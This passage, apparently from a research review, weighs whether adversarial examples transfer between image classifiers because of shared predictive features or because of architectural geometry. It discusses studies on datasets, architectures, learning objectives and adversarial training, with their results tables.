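Some apparent successes may not be transfer. In one attack from Daily Log to UCI, the source network classified 0.4% of the perturbed recordings as "sitting", the attack's chosen answer, while the target network did so for 11.5%. Since the perturbations rarely worked even on the source network, the target network probably just tends to classify disturbed recordings as "sitting". The same tendency could have inflated the result for the chest.

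With these reservations, weaker transfer between distributions favours the shared-feature account, because a common architecture was evidently not enough to preserve transfer. But it does not prove that the lost directions predicted the label. If a convolutional network is trained on pictures without the "cat" texture from the earlier example, nothing in the training favours a filter that detects it, so both the useful response in the centre and the useless one in the corner disappear. Both parts of the shared gradient therefore depend on the data, though only one is predictive. A change of distribution can also alter training itself, for example by changing the contrast of the inputs, which may change the geometry.

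By contrast, when the distributions were closer, architecture affected transfer more than the source of the training data did. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected pictures for three two-class tasks, such as cats against dogs, separately from Bing and from Google. They fine-tuned AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks on each collection and tested how well seven attacks transferred between the networks. Perturbations transferred much better between networks with the same architecture, even when one had learned from Bing pictures and the other from Google pictures. They barely transferred between different architectures, even when both networks had learned from the same collection.

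The shared-feature account also predicts transfer between the Bing and Google collections, because cat pictures from the two search engines probably have most of their brittle features in common. The transfer is therefore not clear support for the geometric account. Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each collection, but the two search engines may have returned some of the same pictures.

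Fine-tuning is a bigger problem, because two networks of one architecture probably started from the same pretrained weights, and their similarity may come from those weights rather than the architecture. Bortsova and colleagues attacked retinal networks trained on about 3,900 images, using adversarial images made with networks of the same architecture trained on other patients. The attack lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 when all the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, but only from 0.61 to 0.60 when they had all started from random weights. Models can share a lot of earlier training data even when their final training sets are disjoint, as was the case for some deepfake detectors.

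### Disjoint sets of classes

Richards and colleagues also varied how many classes the two networks shared, and measured untargeted transfer on those classes. Transfer increased with the number of shared classes on Fashion-MNIST (a correlation of 0.82), CIFAR-10 (0.66) and Mini-ImageNet (0.22), but decreased on CIFAR-100 (−0.31). They then changed the attack to hide a random selection of the source network's outputs while computing each step. With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, while a larger proportion of shared images still increased transfer. An ordinary attack probably pushes an image towards a few convenient wrong classes, which is less useful if the target network doesn't have them.

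A targeted attack is harder still if the source model has no output for the chosen class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, solved this with a proxy class. They combined ImageNet classes into 30 groups of five, such as a "big cat" group of cougars, lynxes, snow leopards, jaguars and tigers. They trained the source models on 15 groups and the target models on the other 15. One split put related groups, such as lizards and snakes, on opposite sides. A harder split had fewer close relatives across the two sides, with all four dog groups on the source side and both cat groups on the target side.

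They first ran the target models on unmodified images from the source model's classes and recorded the predictions. If a target model often classified lizards as "snake", then "lizard" could serve as the proxy for "snake". A ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network produced much the same pattern of predictions, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the data.

They perturbed pictures of other things towards the proxy class "lizard" to get them classified as "snake", using a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 at once, with ten steps and a limit of 16/255. They compared two attacks. The output-layer attack lowers the source models' loss for the proxy class, like targeted PGD but with momentum between steps. The hidden-layer attack uses small classifiers that detect the proxy class from the source models' internal values. It increases these classifiers' confidence in the proxy class and moves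 the internal values away from those of the original picture. The table gives targeted success for some pairs from the easier split, averaged over six target architectures.

| Chosen class | Proxy class | Output-layer attack | Hidden-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
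| Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| Crab | Fish | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Success was highest for classes that look alike, and in the harder split the best pair, large vehicles and trains, reached only 44.8%. Some pairs almost never worked, even though all the pairs in the table were among those that the target models most readily associated on unmodified pictures. Success also depended on the starting picture: the hidden-layer attack produced "snake" from 84% of pictures of monkeys but only 32% of pictures of clothing.

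The shared-feature account predicts this dependence on the pair of classes, which appears even in the weaker attack. The perturbations towards "lizard" caused errors on 31.6% of pictures. If these errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 2.3% of pictures would have become "snake". The actual figure was more than five times as high, but for boats and large vehicles it was below the even share.

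A general sensitivity from shared design would not explain why the target model so often returns the chosen class, but it could explain some of the other errors. Perturbations from the hidden-layer attack towards "boat" fooled the target models 59.9% of the time, although only 2.1% of the pictures were classified as "large vehicle". At a perturbation size of 16/255, damage to the picture could also account for some of these errors.

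Some of the features behind the successful attacks may have been robust rather than brittle. Lizards and snakes both have visible scales, for example, and the hidden-layer attack may have added faint traces of robust features as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models share features across tasks than that the shared features are brittle.

Inkawhich and colleagues found the same dependence on class pairs in a larger test, which transferred perturbations from ImageNet models to models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. Perturbing images towards "mountain tent" made the scene models classify them as "campsite" 59.5% of the time, but perturbing them towards "geyser" produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time.

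## Changing the architecture, the pretraining or the learning objective

Researchers have also kept the data fixed and changed the network's architecture, its pretraining or the task it learns. The strongest evidence for an architectural cause comes from networks that have not yet been trained on natural images.

### Directions an architecture prefers

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave convolutional networks a task that a linear classifier can solve (*Neural Anisotropy Directions*, 2020). Each artificial picture is x = εyv + w, where the label y is 1 or −1, v is a fixed direction in pixel space and w is random noise at right angles to v. Only the component along v predicts the label. They chose wave patterns of different spatial frequencies for v and trained a new network on 10,000 pictures for each pattern.

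The datasets differ only by a rotation, so a network without directional preferences would do equally well for every direction v. But a DenseNet fitted nearly all the training labels and generalised for only a few directions, and logistic regression did better. Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring positions in a single value, seem to be a major cause. Removing them made accuracy similar across frequencies.

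They also found a way to identify an architecture's preferred directions without training it. They drew many sets of random starting weights, computed the gradient ∇f of the network's output with respect to the input, and averaged the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ. The eigenvectors of this average, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, are the neural anisotropy directions. An untrained network's output tends to change most along the first one. On the artificial task, accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last.

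Two experiments tested these directions on CIFAR-10. The first added a faint artificial pattern to every training picture that identified its class. When the pattern lay along the first directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and did badly on unmodified test pictures. When it lay along the last ones, the network learned the ordinary features and generalised almost perfectly. The second experiment rotated the pictures so that content along the first directions moved to the last and vice versa. This loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training set, but their test accuracy was much lower.

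An architecture therefore helps determine which useful features a network learns. This partly supports the geometric account, but aligned gradients must also agree in sign, and the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ cannot show whether they do because it is the same for ∇f and −∇f. Reversing the signs of a network's last-layer weights reverses its input gradient, and the usual random initialisation makes both versions equally likely. The input gradients of two untrained networks with independent starting weights therefore have an expected cosine of zero, however strongly the architectures favour the same features.

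### How training supplies the sign

A linear model shows how the data and the architecture can combine. Let f(x) = θᵀAx, where the architecture fixes the matrix A and training adjusts θ from random weights with mean zero. The input gradient of f is Aᵀθ. After one training step of size η on half the squared error, its average over starting weights is

η AᵀA c, with c = Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training pictures. If each pixel value has mean zero, the entries of c measure how strongly the pixels correlate with the label. The labels therefore supply the sign, and AᵀA determines where the network applies it.

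Suppose a picture has two values, one from the centre and one from a corner, and the network can only use their sum, so A = (1, 1). If the centre value predicts the label and the corner value doesn't, c is proportional to (1, 0), but the average gradient is proportional to (1, 1). The gradients of separately initialised networks then align on both values, and half the squared length of their shared gradient lies along the corner value. With random labels, c would be close to zero and the alignment would disappear for both values. So alignment that depends on the labels need not lie entirely along predictive directions.

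The architecture of a deep network continues to matter as training begins. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) studied G, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over starting weights and inputs. They proved that the initial change in G is proportional to S, the covariance of the training images, for a wide network with one fully connected hidden layer. For a linear convolutional network with pooling, the initial change is proportional to GSG, so the network's sensitivity hardly changes at first in directions to which it was barely sensitive before training. They conjecture that much the same holds for other architectures throughout training.

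They also report that the early change in G doesn't depend on the labels. This is consistent with the linear model, in which the labels affect the average gradient but don't initially affect the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. Training on pictures without useful labels can therefore change which directions networks are sensitive to without giving separately trained networks the same sign along those directions.

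The experiments also support the conjecture for some nonlinear tasks. When two classes formed concentric circles in a plane, fully connected networks could learn to separate them whatever the plane's orientation, but a ResNet-18 usually failed if the orientation was random. A vision transformer also had directional preferences, so replacing a convolutional network with a transformer still leaves an architecture with its own geometry.

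### Decision boundaries that follow the data

Directional preferences don't fully determine what a trained network responds to. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest change within a chosen set of directions that alters a network's answer. The length of that change is called the margin. A small margin means the network is sensitive to those directions.

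The first experiment used a fully connected network trained on artificial data with 100 dimensions, one of which predicted the label. The median margin was 2.5 along the predictive dimension and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, so the network had become largely insensitive to the dimensions that didn't predict the label.

On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low spatial frequencies (broad shapes) and large at high ones (fine detail). This pattern largely reversed, though not exactly, when new networks were trained on images with the low and high frequencies swapped. If the architecture alone had determined the pattern, it would have stayed the same.

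They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. A DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered pictures was insensitive to high-frequency changes, but its accuracy on the original test pictures fell by only about three percentage points. A network trained on the original pictures classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, because it had come to depend on fine detail that the DenseNet-121 barely needed.

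The researchers conclude that networks create boundaries only where they find predictive features. The filtering experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it removes all high-frequency variation, whether or not it predicts the label. A better test would swap the fine detail between images of different classes, so that it still varied but no longer predicted the label. If convolutional networks trained on these images still had aligned gradients at high frequencies, the shared-feature account could not explain it.

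Some evidence also suggests that the form of adversarial perturbations depends on the architecture. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes the fine detail in many perturbations to the small filters of convolutional networks, because a filter confined to a small area cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. Vision transformers had much less of this high-frequency bias but were about as easy to attack.

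### Transfer among 69 architectures

If architectures prefer different directions, attacks should transfer less between them even when the training data are the same. The relabelling study's plot covered only five architectures, whereas Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They used PGD with 50 steps and a limit of 8/255, and averaged the success rates in both directions for each pair. They also trained ResNet-50s and small vision transformers (ViT-S) in several ways. Their scores are average logarithms, which correspond to these typical success rates:

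| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

Across the 69 architectures, the typical rate was 15%. The broad type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, influenced similarity most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as basic components such as normalisation layers and activation functions.

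Transfer evidently stayed high between networks with independent starting weights, so it doesn't require shared ones. The drop to 15% counts against the view that the data alone determine which brittle features a network learns. But the 69 networks also differed in their starting weights, settings and parts of their training regimes, so architecture probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Changing only the training regime more than halved the rate for both kinds of network.

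### Features under other learning objectives

When networks learn different tasks from the same pictures, the shared-feature account predicts that their adversarial directions will align less, while the geometric account predicts little change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the role of the task in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*.

They compared supervised classification with three objectives that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to a picture.

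Following Ilyas and colleagues, they used supervised networks to build one dataset meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. They trained a network on each dataset under each objective, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values and tested the classifier on natural pictures. Their measure, relative usefulness, is this accuracy divided by the accuracy after training on the original pictures. The table gives the worst value they report across the four objectives.

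| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures in 200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The 0.134 figure may be too high, since the detailed results include 0.074 for contrastive learning on the same dataset. Under supervised learning, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet had a relative usefulness of 0.645.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective and not real features. But this changes what "useful" means, since a feature still correlates with the label even if a network doesn't learn it without labels.

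The other objectives might also miss a predictive pattern simply because it is faint. For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical picture is at a distance of about 14 from the average picture, and the perturbation accounts for only about a thousandth of the squared distance. A network that fills in missing pixels gains almost nothing by representing the pattern, while a supervised network gains a lot because the pattern is the main clue to the label in these pictures.

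But the faintness of the patterns can't explain all the results. Li and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 datasets from the three networks trained without labels. They started from random noise instead of pictures, so that no visible content competed with the patterns. The table gives accuracy on natural pictures after training on these datasets. Guessing would give 10%.

| Objective of the network that supplied the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
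|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Contrastive training on the patterns from the contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy, so those patterns contained information about natural pictures. Supervised training on the same pictures reached only 18.7%, even though it used the labels. The two objectives seem to lead networks to rely on largely different patterns. The datasets from the other two networks are less informative, because even training with the matching objective gave low accuracy.

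To test whether attacks transfer between objectives, Li and colleagues added linear classifiers to the four kinds of network and attacked the classification loss each time. Perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different objectives. Li and colleagues infer that the objective matters much more than the architecture.

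This comparison mixes the two factors, because the masked model was a vision transformer and the diffusion model was a U-Net, a network that outputs a whole picture. Only the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNets. Their training also differed greatly, with 50 passes through the data for the supervised network and 2,000 for the contrastive one. Still, the poor transfer between them is evidence that a shared ResNet design doesn't ensure transfer. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that differences in training, some involving self-supervision, reduced transfer within one architecture.

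In another test, attacking the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while pushing the network's internal values away from those of the original picture reduced it to 33.2%. Weak transfer between losses can therefore result from the attacker's choice of loss as well as from what the network has learned.

These results count more against the claim that brittle features depend only on the data than against the shared-feature account as a whole. The data contain many patterns that predict the label, and the objective influences which of them a network learns, so two supervised networks can share brittle features that a contrastive network lacks. But the results also fit a geometric explanation, in which networks trained with different objectives are sensitive to different directions that don't predict the label. Poor transfer is not enough to establish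 whether the directions the networks fail to share are predictive.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Which wrong class a target model chooses is more informative than whether it was fooled. If a perturbation works by adding evidence that both the source and target models use, they should usually give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, counting only pictures that both models had classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source.

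When the target was fooled, it usually made the same mistake as the source. Across the reported comparisons, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall rate at which the target was fooled. Untargeted attacks often produced the same mistake even on pictures of 100 kinds of aircraft, where a random choice would almost never match, so general fragility doesn't explain the agreement.

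But even networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes about 20% of the time under single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a ten-class dataset of larger images. Larger perturbations raised the rate of same mistakes without lowering the rate of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain brittle evidence for several classes, which models weigh differently. To test this, they perturbed pictures so that one network would answer a randomly chosen class t₁ and another would answer t₂. This worked for more than 90% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then trained new networks on the perturbed pictures, using either t₁ or t₂ as the labels, and tested them on natural pictures. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

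| Attacked networks | Label | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (t₁) and VGG-16 (t₂) | t₁ | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 (t₁) and VGG-16 (t₂) | t₂ | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | t₁ | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | t₂ | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In most cases, new networks trained on the same perturbed pictures with either set of labels learned something about natural pictures. The perturbations therefore contained useful evidence for both classes. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may have contributed to the networks' accuracy on natural pictures.

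The 10.2% on CIFAR-10 is close to chance, although Waseda and colleagues describe every result as better than chance. The ResNet-18 learned essentially nothing from the patterns aimed at the VGG-16, while a new VGG-16 learned a great deal from them. The patterns may have been specific to VGG networks, but a ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the same situation on STL-10, so the CIFAR-10 result may instead come from a failed training run.

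In a further experiment, Waseda and colleagues tested whether attacking more networks at once favours evidence the networks share. They computed targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, with and without a DenseNet-121 as a second source, and tried them on a VGG-16. With the DenseNet added, the number of pictures out of 5,000 that produced the same mistake in the ResNet and the VGG rose from 426 to 842, although the attack fooled the ResNet less often. As a share of the pictures that fooled the ResNet, same mistakes rose from 9% to 28%. Different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but their share rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%.

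The shared-feature account explains both kinds of mistake if models use overlapping features but weight them differently. But a shared direction with no predictive value could also lead models to make the same mistake, for example if two convolutional networks both respond to a "cat" texture in a corner. The relabelling test shows that the perturbations contain useful patterns, but it doesn't show that those patterns caused each mistake. Waseda and colleagues also leave open whether another mechanism contributes.

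### Backbone, pretraining and training data

Classifiers can also share sensitivities because many of them start with weights from another task. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) reports that models fine-tuned from ImageNet weights inherit adversarial vulnerability, and attributes this to non-robust features learned during pretraining. Such a feature might have helped to recognise ImageNet's objects but predict nothing in the new task, where sensitivity to it would be a bug that the fine-tuned models share.

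*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates pretraining from the other factors using 60 detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The detectors cover every combination of six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet and face recognition) and five training sets with different kinds of manipulation.

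The researchers attacked every detector on 2,000 manipulated pictures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the resulting images on the other 59 detectors. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate.

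| Shared factor | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer), different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared pretraining and training data mattered most for the second attack. Its perturbations must still work after small changes to the image, and they must push the source model past its decision threshold by a set margin. Either requirement might favour patterns that networks with different architectures have learned from shared data, but the study doesn't test this.

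Copied weights can't explain all of pretraining's large effect, because detectors with different backbones cannot start from the same weights. Only 120 of the 870 source-target pairs have matching backbones. Even if sharing pretraining had raised success by the maximum 100 points in all 120, they would have contributed only 13.8 points to the average increase of 21.3 points. The rest must come from pairs with different backbones. By the same reasoning, pairs with matching backbones could contribute at most 9.1 of the 19.0 points for training data. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, shared training data therefore increased transfer across architectures, as the shared-feature account predicts.

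The AutoAttack results fit the geometric account better, because the exact backbone had a large effect even when the pretraining and training data of both detectors were held fixed. But a backbone can also affect which predictive features a network learns, as the preferred directions of untrained networks suggest. The study didn't test whether the perturbations predict anything in natural pictures, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

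Each of the 60 configurations was trained only once. The researchers estimated uncertainty by leaving out one detector at a time, and all eight effects remained statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that a single unusual detector produced the results, but the method doesn't measure how much the results would change with new random seeds.

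## Why adversarially trained models align more closely

Recent comparisons often find that gradients align more closely between adversarially trained networks than between normally trained ones. Adversarial training changes which patterns a network can rely on, but not the pictures, the labels or the architecture. If shared non-robust features were the only cause of gradient alignment, networks that had learned to ignore those features should align less. Below, "robust" means adversarially trained, although many of these networks resist only small perturbations.

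### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four robust ones. Each group had two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They reduced each input gradient to an adversarial sensitivity map. An entry in the map is 0 if the gradient at that pixel value is at most 10⁻⁵ in size, and otherwise 1 or −1, depending on its sign. The similarity of two networks is the average cosine between their maps over 100 pictures that all the networks classify correctly. If the maps have n_A and n_B non-zero entries, and their signs agree at a positions and conflict at b, the cosine is

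(a − b)/√(n_A n_B).

The similarity was positive between robust networks, even between a convolutional network and a transformer, but near zero for pairs that included an ordinary network. The robust networks' maps also concentrated on the object in the picture, but that alone would not make the similarity positive, because a and b would be about equal if two networks were sensitive to the same pixels with unrelated signs. So the robust networks must also tend to agree on whether raising a pixel value increases or reduces the loss.

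The table shows how often PGD attacks made on one robust network (the source) succeeded against another (the target), with perturbations limited to 4/255. Where the source and target are the same, the attack was direct.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
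| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Attacks transfer between different robust networks 5.8% of the time on average, about twice the 2.8% for attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 on the other ordinary networks. This understates the difference, because robust networks are hard to fool even directly. As a share of the rate at which direct attacks fool the target, transfer between robust networks averages 18% and ranges from 10% to 32%. The share for ordinary networks stays close to 2.8%, because direct attacks of this size fool them almost every time. The type of source network also made little difference to the robust ResNet-50. Attacks from the ConvNeXt-B fooled it about as often as attacks from the two transformers did.

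Wang and colleagues also tried OPS, an attack designed to transfer. Between ordinary networks it succeeded 14.3% of the time at 4/255, five times as often as PGD, but between robust networks it did no better than PGD (5.9%). They conclude that robust networks are similar enough for a simple attack to transfer. But OPS was much worse than PGD at fooling the robust networks directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

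The same pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures, using either CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, or one of three robust versions of it. Perturbations made using CLIP fooled the systems with robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Perturbations made using one robust version fooled the systems with the other robust versions 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while direct attacks succeeded about 13% of the time. The robust versions all started from CLIP's weights, which may help attacks transfer among them, but this shared origin was evidently not enough to make attacks from CLIP itself transfer well.

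### Transfer from robust and ordinary sources

*Defense That Attacks* covers more architectures and larger perturbations. It adversarially trains 36 ImageNet architectures with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and compares them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests use four small networks as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack, with a limit of 16/255, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the picture and adds momentum between steps. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 pictures.

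| Source | Target | Before attack | After attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

The perturbation limit is eight times the one used in training, so the perturbations could lower accuracy just by degrading the images. But robust targets kept three quarters of their accuracy under perturbations of the same size from ordinary sources. Most of the accuracy lost to perturbations from robust sources must therefore be due to the direction of those perturbations.

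Among adversarially trained networks, attacks still transferred better within an architecture family than between families. Attacks between convolutional networks reduced accuracy to 9.0%, and attacks from a small vision transformer reduced a larger one's accuracy to 6.9%. Attacks from convolutional networks on a transformer left 19.3% accuracy, and attacks in the opposite direction left 23.8%.

Robust sources lose their advantage over ordinary ones when the target is a closely related ordinary network. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while attacks from a robust DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12.0%. The ordinary source was also more effective from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 (14.4% against 22.9%) and from the small vision transformer to the larger one (33.9% against 39.5%). These pairs seem to share sensitivities that adversarial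 training removes, which is consistent with both accounts.

At smaller perturbation sizes, robust sources can be much worse against ordinary targets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared ordinary and robust sources at 4/255, using a WideResNet-101-2 of each kind for the attacks that need a single source. Robust sources lowered the success rate by an average of 35 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50, but raised it by about six points against robust targets. For example, one attack on a robust Swin-L succeeded 8.2% of the time from the robust source and 0.5% from the ordinary one. At small sizes, then, similar training of the source and target matters more than the robustness of the source.

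### A little robustness

The degree of robustness also matters. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean lengths (ε). For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they chose a random wrong class and ran a 300-step targeted attack with momentum, random changes to the picture and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the targeted success rate on networks with no adversarial training.

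| Target | ε = 0 (ordinary source) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Adversarial examples from slightly robust source models transferred much better than those from ordinary ones, even to CLIP, which was trained with a different objective. Attacks on convolutional targets worked best when the source was trained with an ε of about 0.1, and attacks on transformers worked best when it was somewhat more robust. More robust sources than these were less successful, but against targets trained with ε = 3, success rose substantially as the source became more robust.

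Springer and colleagues also tested whether the networks' features transfer along with the chosen class. They altered one picture, again within 16/255, until its values in the source's last hidden layer were close to those of another picture. They then fed both pictures to a target network and measured the cosine between its hidden values for the two. A high cosine means that a change that makes the pictures' hidden values similar in the source also makes them similar in the target. The averages cover 9,900 pairs of pictures.

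| Target | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The changes along each row are more informative than the differences between rows, because some networks give similar hidden values to any two pictures. That may be why CLIP has a cosine of 0.53 with the ordinary source, even though that source's targeted attacks almost never fooled it. Along the rows, the cosines rise and fall roughly as targeted success does. Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks share only a few features, or a few especially vulnerable ones, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. They suggest that very robust sources do worse because they ignore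 brittle features that ordinary targets still use.

The most effective amount of robustness is small. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, changes each value by only 0.07/255. A network that resists such changes can still depend on many brittle patterns. Adversarial training at this level may mainly remove sensitivities peculiar to one network. Crawford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest the same, since most of the smallest perturbations that fooled one network barely affected others. If so, a slightly robust network keeps most of the shared brittle features and loses many of the peculiar sensitivities that obscure them.

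### Brittle parts of robust patterns

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* used robust source models. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguishes brittle features that respond to small parts of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. It calls the first kind "entangled" with robust features.

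The CIFAR-10 test for entanglement used pictures built to match a robust network's hidden values. A network trained on relabelled pictures with random targets scored 21% to 23% on them when the robust network had an ε of 1/16 or more, but leaked robust features could explain part of this. Under the fixed rule, which prevents most leakage, the scores were 11% to 14%, close to the 10% expected by chance. These results are therefore only weak evidence for entanglement. Fixed-rule scores were higher on a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller pictures, at 22% to 24%, but the chance level there is less certain.

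Entanglement would explain why robust features are more universal. Many small details can indicate that a picture shows a dog, and each ordinary network may learn a different selection of them, while robust networks have to use the larger pattern. In support of this, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of the test pictures correctly when another ordinary network had supplied the features, and 83.7% when a robust network (ε = 1/32) had. But altering a robust network's hidden values takes larger changes to a picture, and the construction did not limit the size of those changes, so the pictures made with the robust network may have contained stronger evidence for the label.

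### Shared features, a common constraint or smoother gradients

The example with cats and dogs shows how alignment can rise when a shared brittle feature disappears. Suppose one network's score has the gradient (1, 20, 20) with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃, and another's has (1, 20, −20). They share the useful, brittle x₂ but have opposite weights on the useless x₃, so their cosine is only 1/801. If an attacker can change each value by 0.1, a cat's worst-case score with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ is

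w₁ + 0.05w₂ − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|).

Any weight on x₂ or x₃ lowers this score, while a positive weight on x₁ raises it. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weights on the brittle values x₂ and x₃ to zero in both networks, and the cosine rises to 1.

Higher alignment after adversarial training therefore shows that non-robust features aren't the only possible cause of alignment, but they may still have been important before that training. The cosine can rise while the shared sensitivity shrinks, as long as the sensitivities specific to each network shrink proportionally more.

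In this example, adversarial training and the data jointly cause the alignment. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, and the data determine which sensitivities are worth keeping. The penalty would be a separate cause only if it also aligned networks along directions that don't predict the label.

Some evidence suggests that the constraint's effect extends across architectures and datasets. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, each trained with and without adversarial training. Statistics of the perturbations that fooled the networks differed far more between training methods than between architectures. But perturbations with similar statistics can still point in different directions. More directly, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*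 (2022) examined whether one network ignores the same input changes that another ignores. Adversarial training increased this overlap between ResNets and VGG networks. It also increased the overlap between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, so the effect does not depend on identical classes. But the two datasets contain similar photographs, and networks trained on them may well need some of the same robust features.

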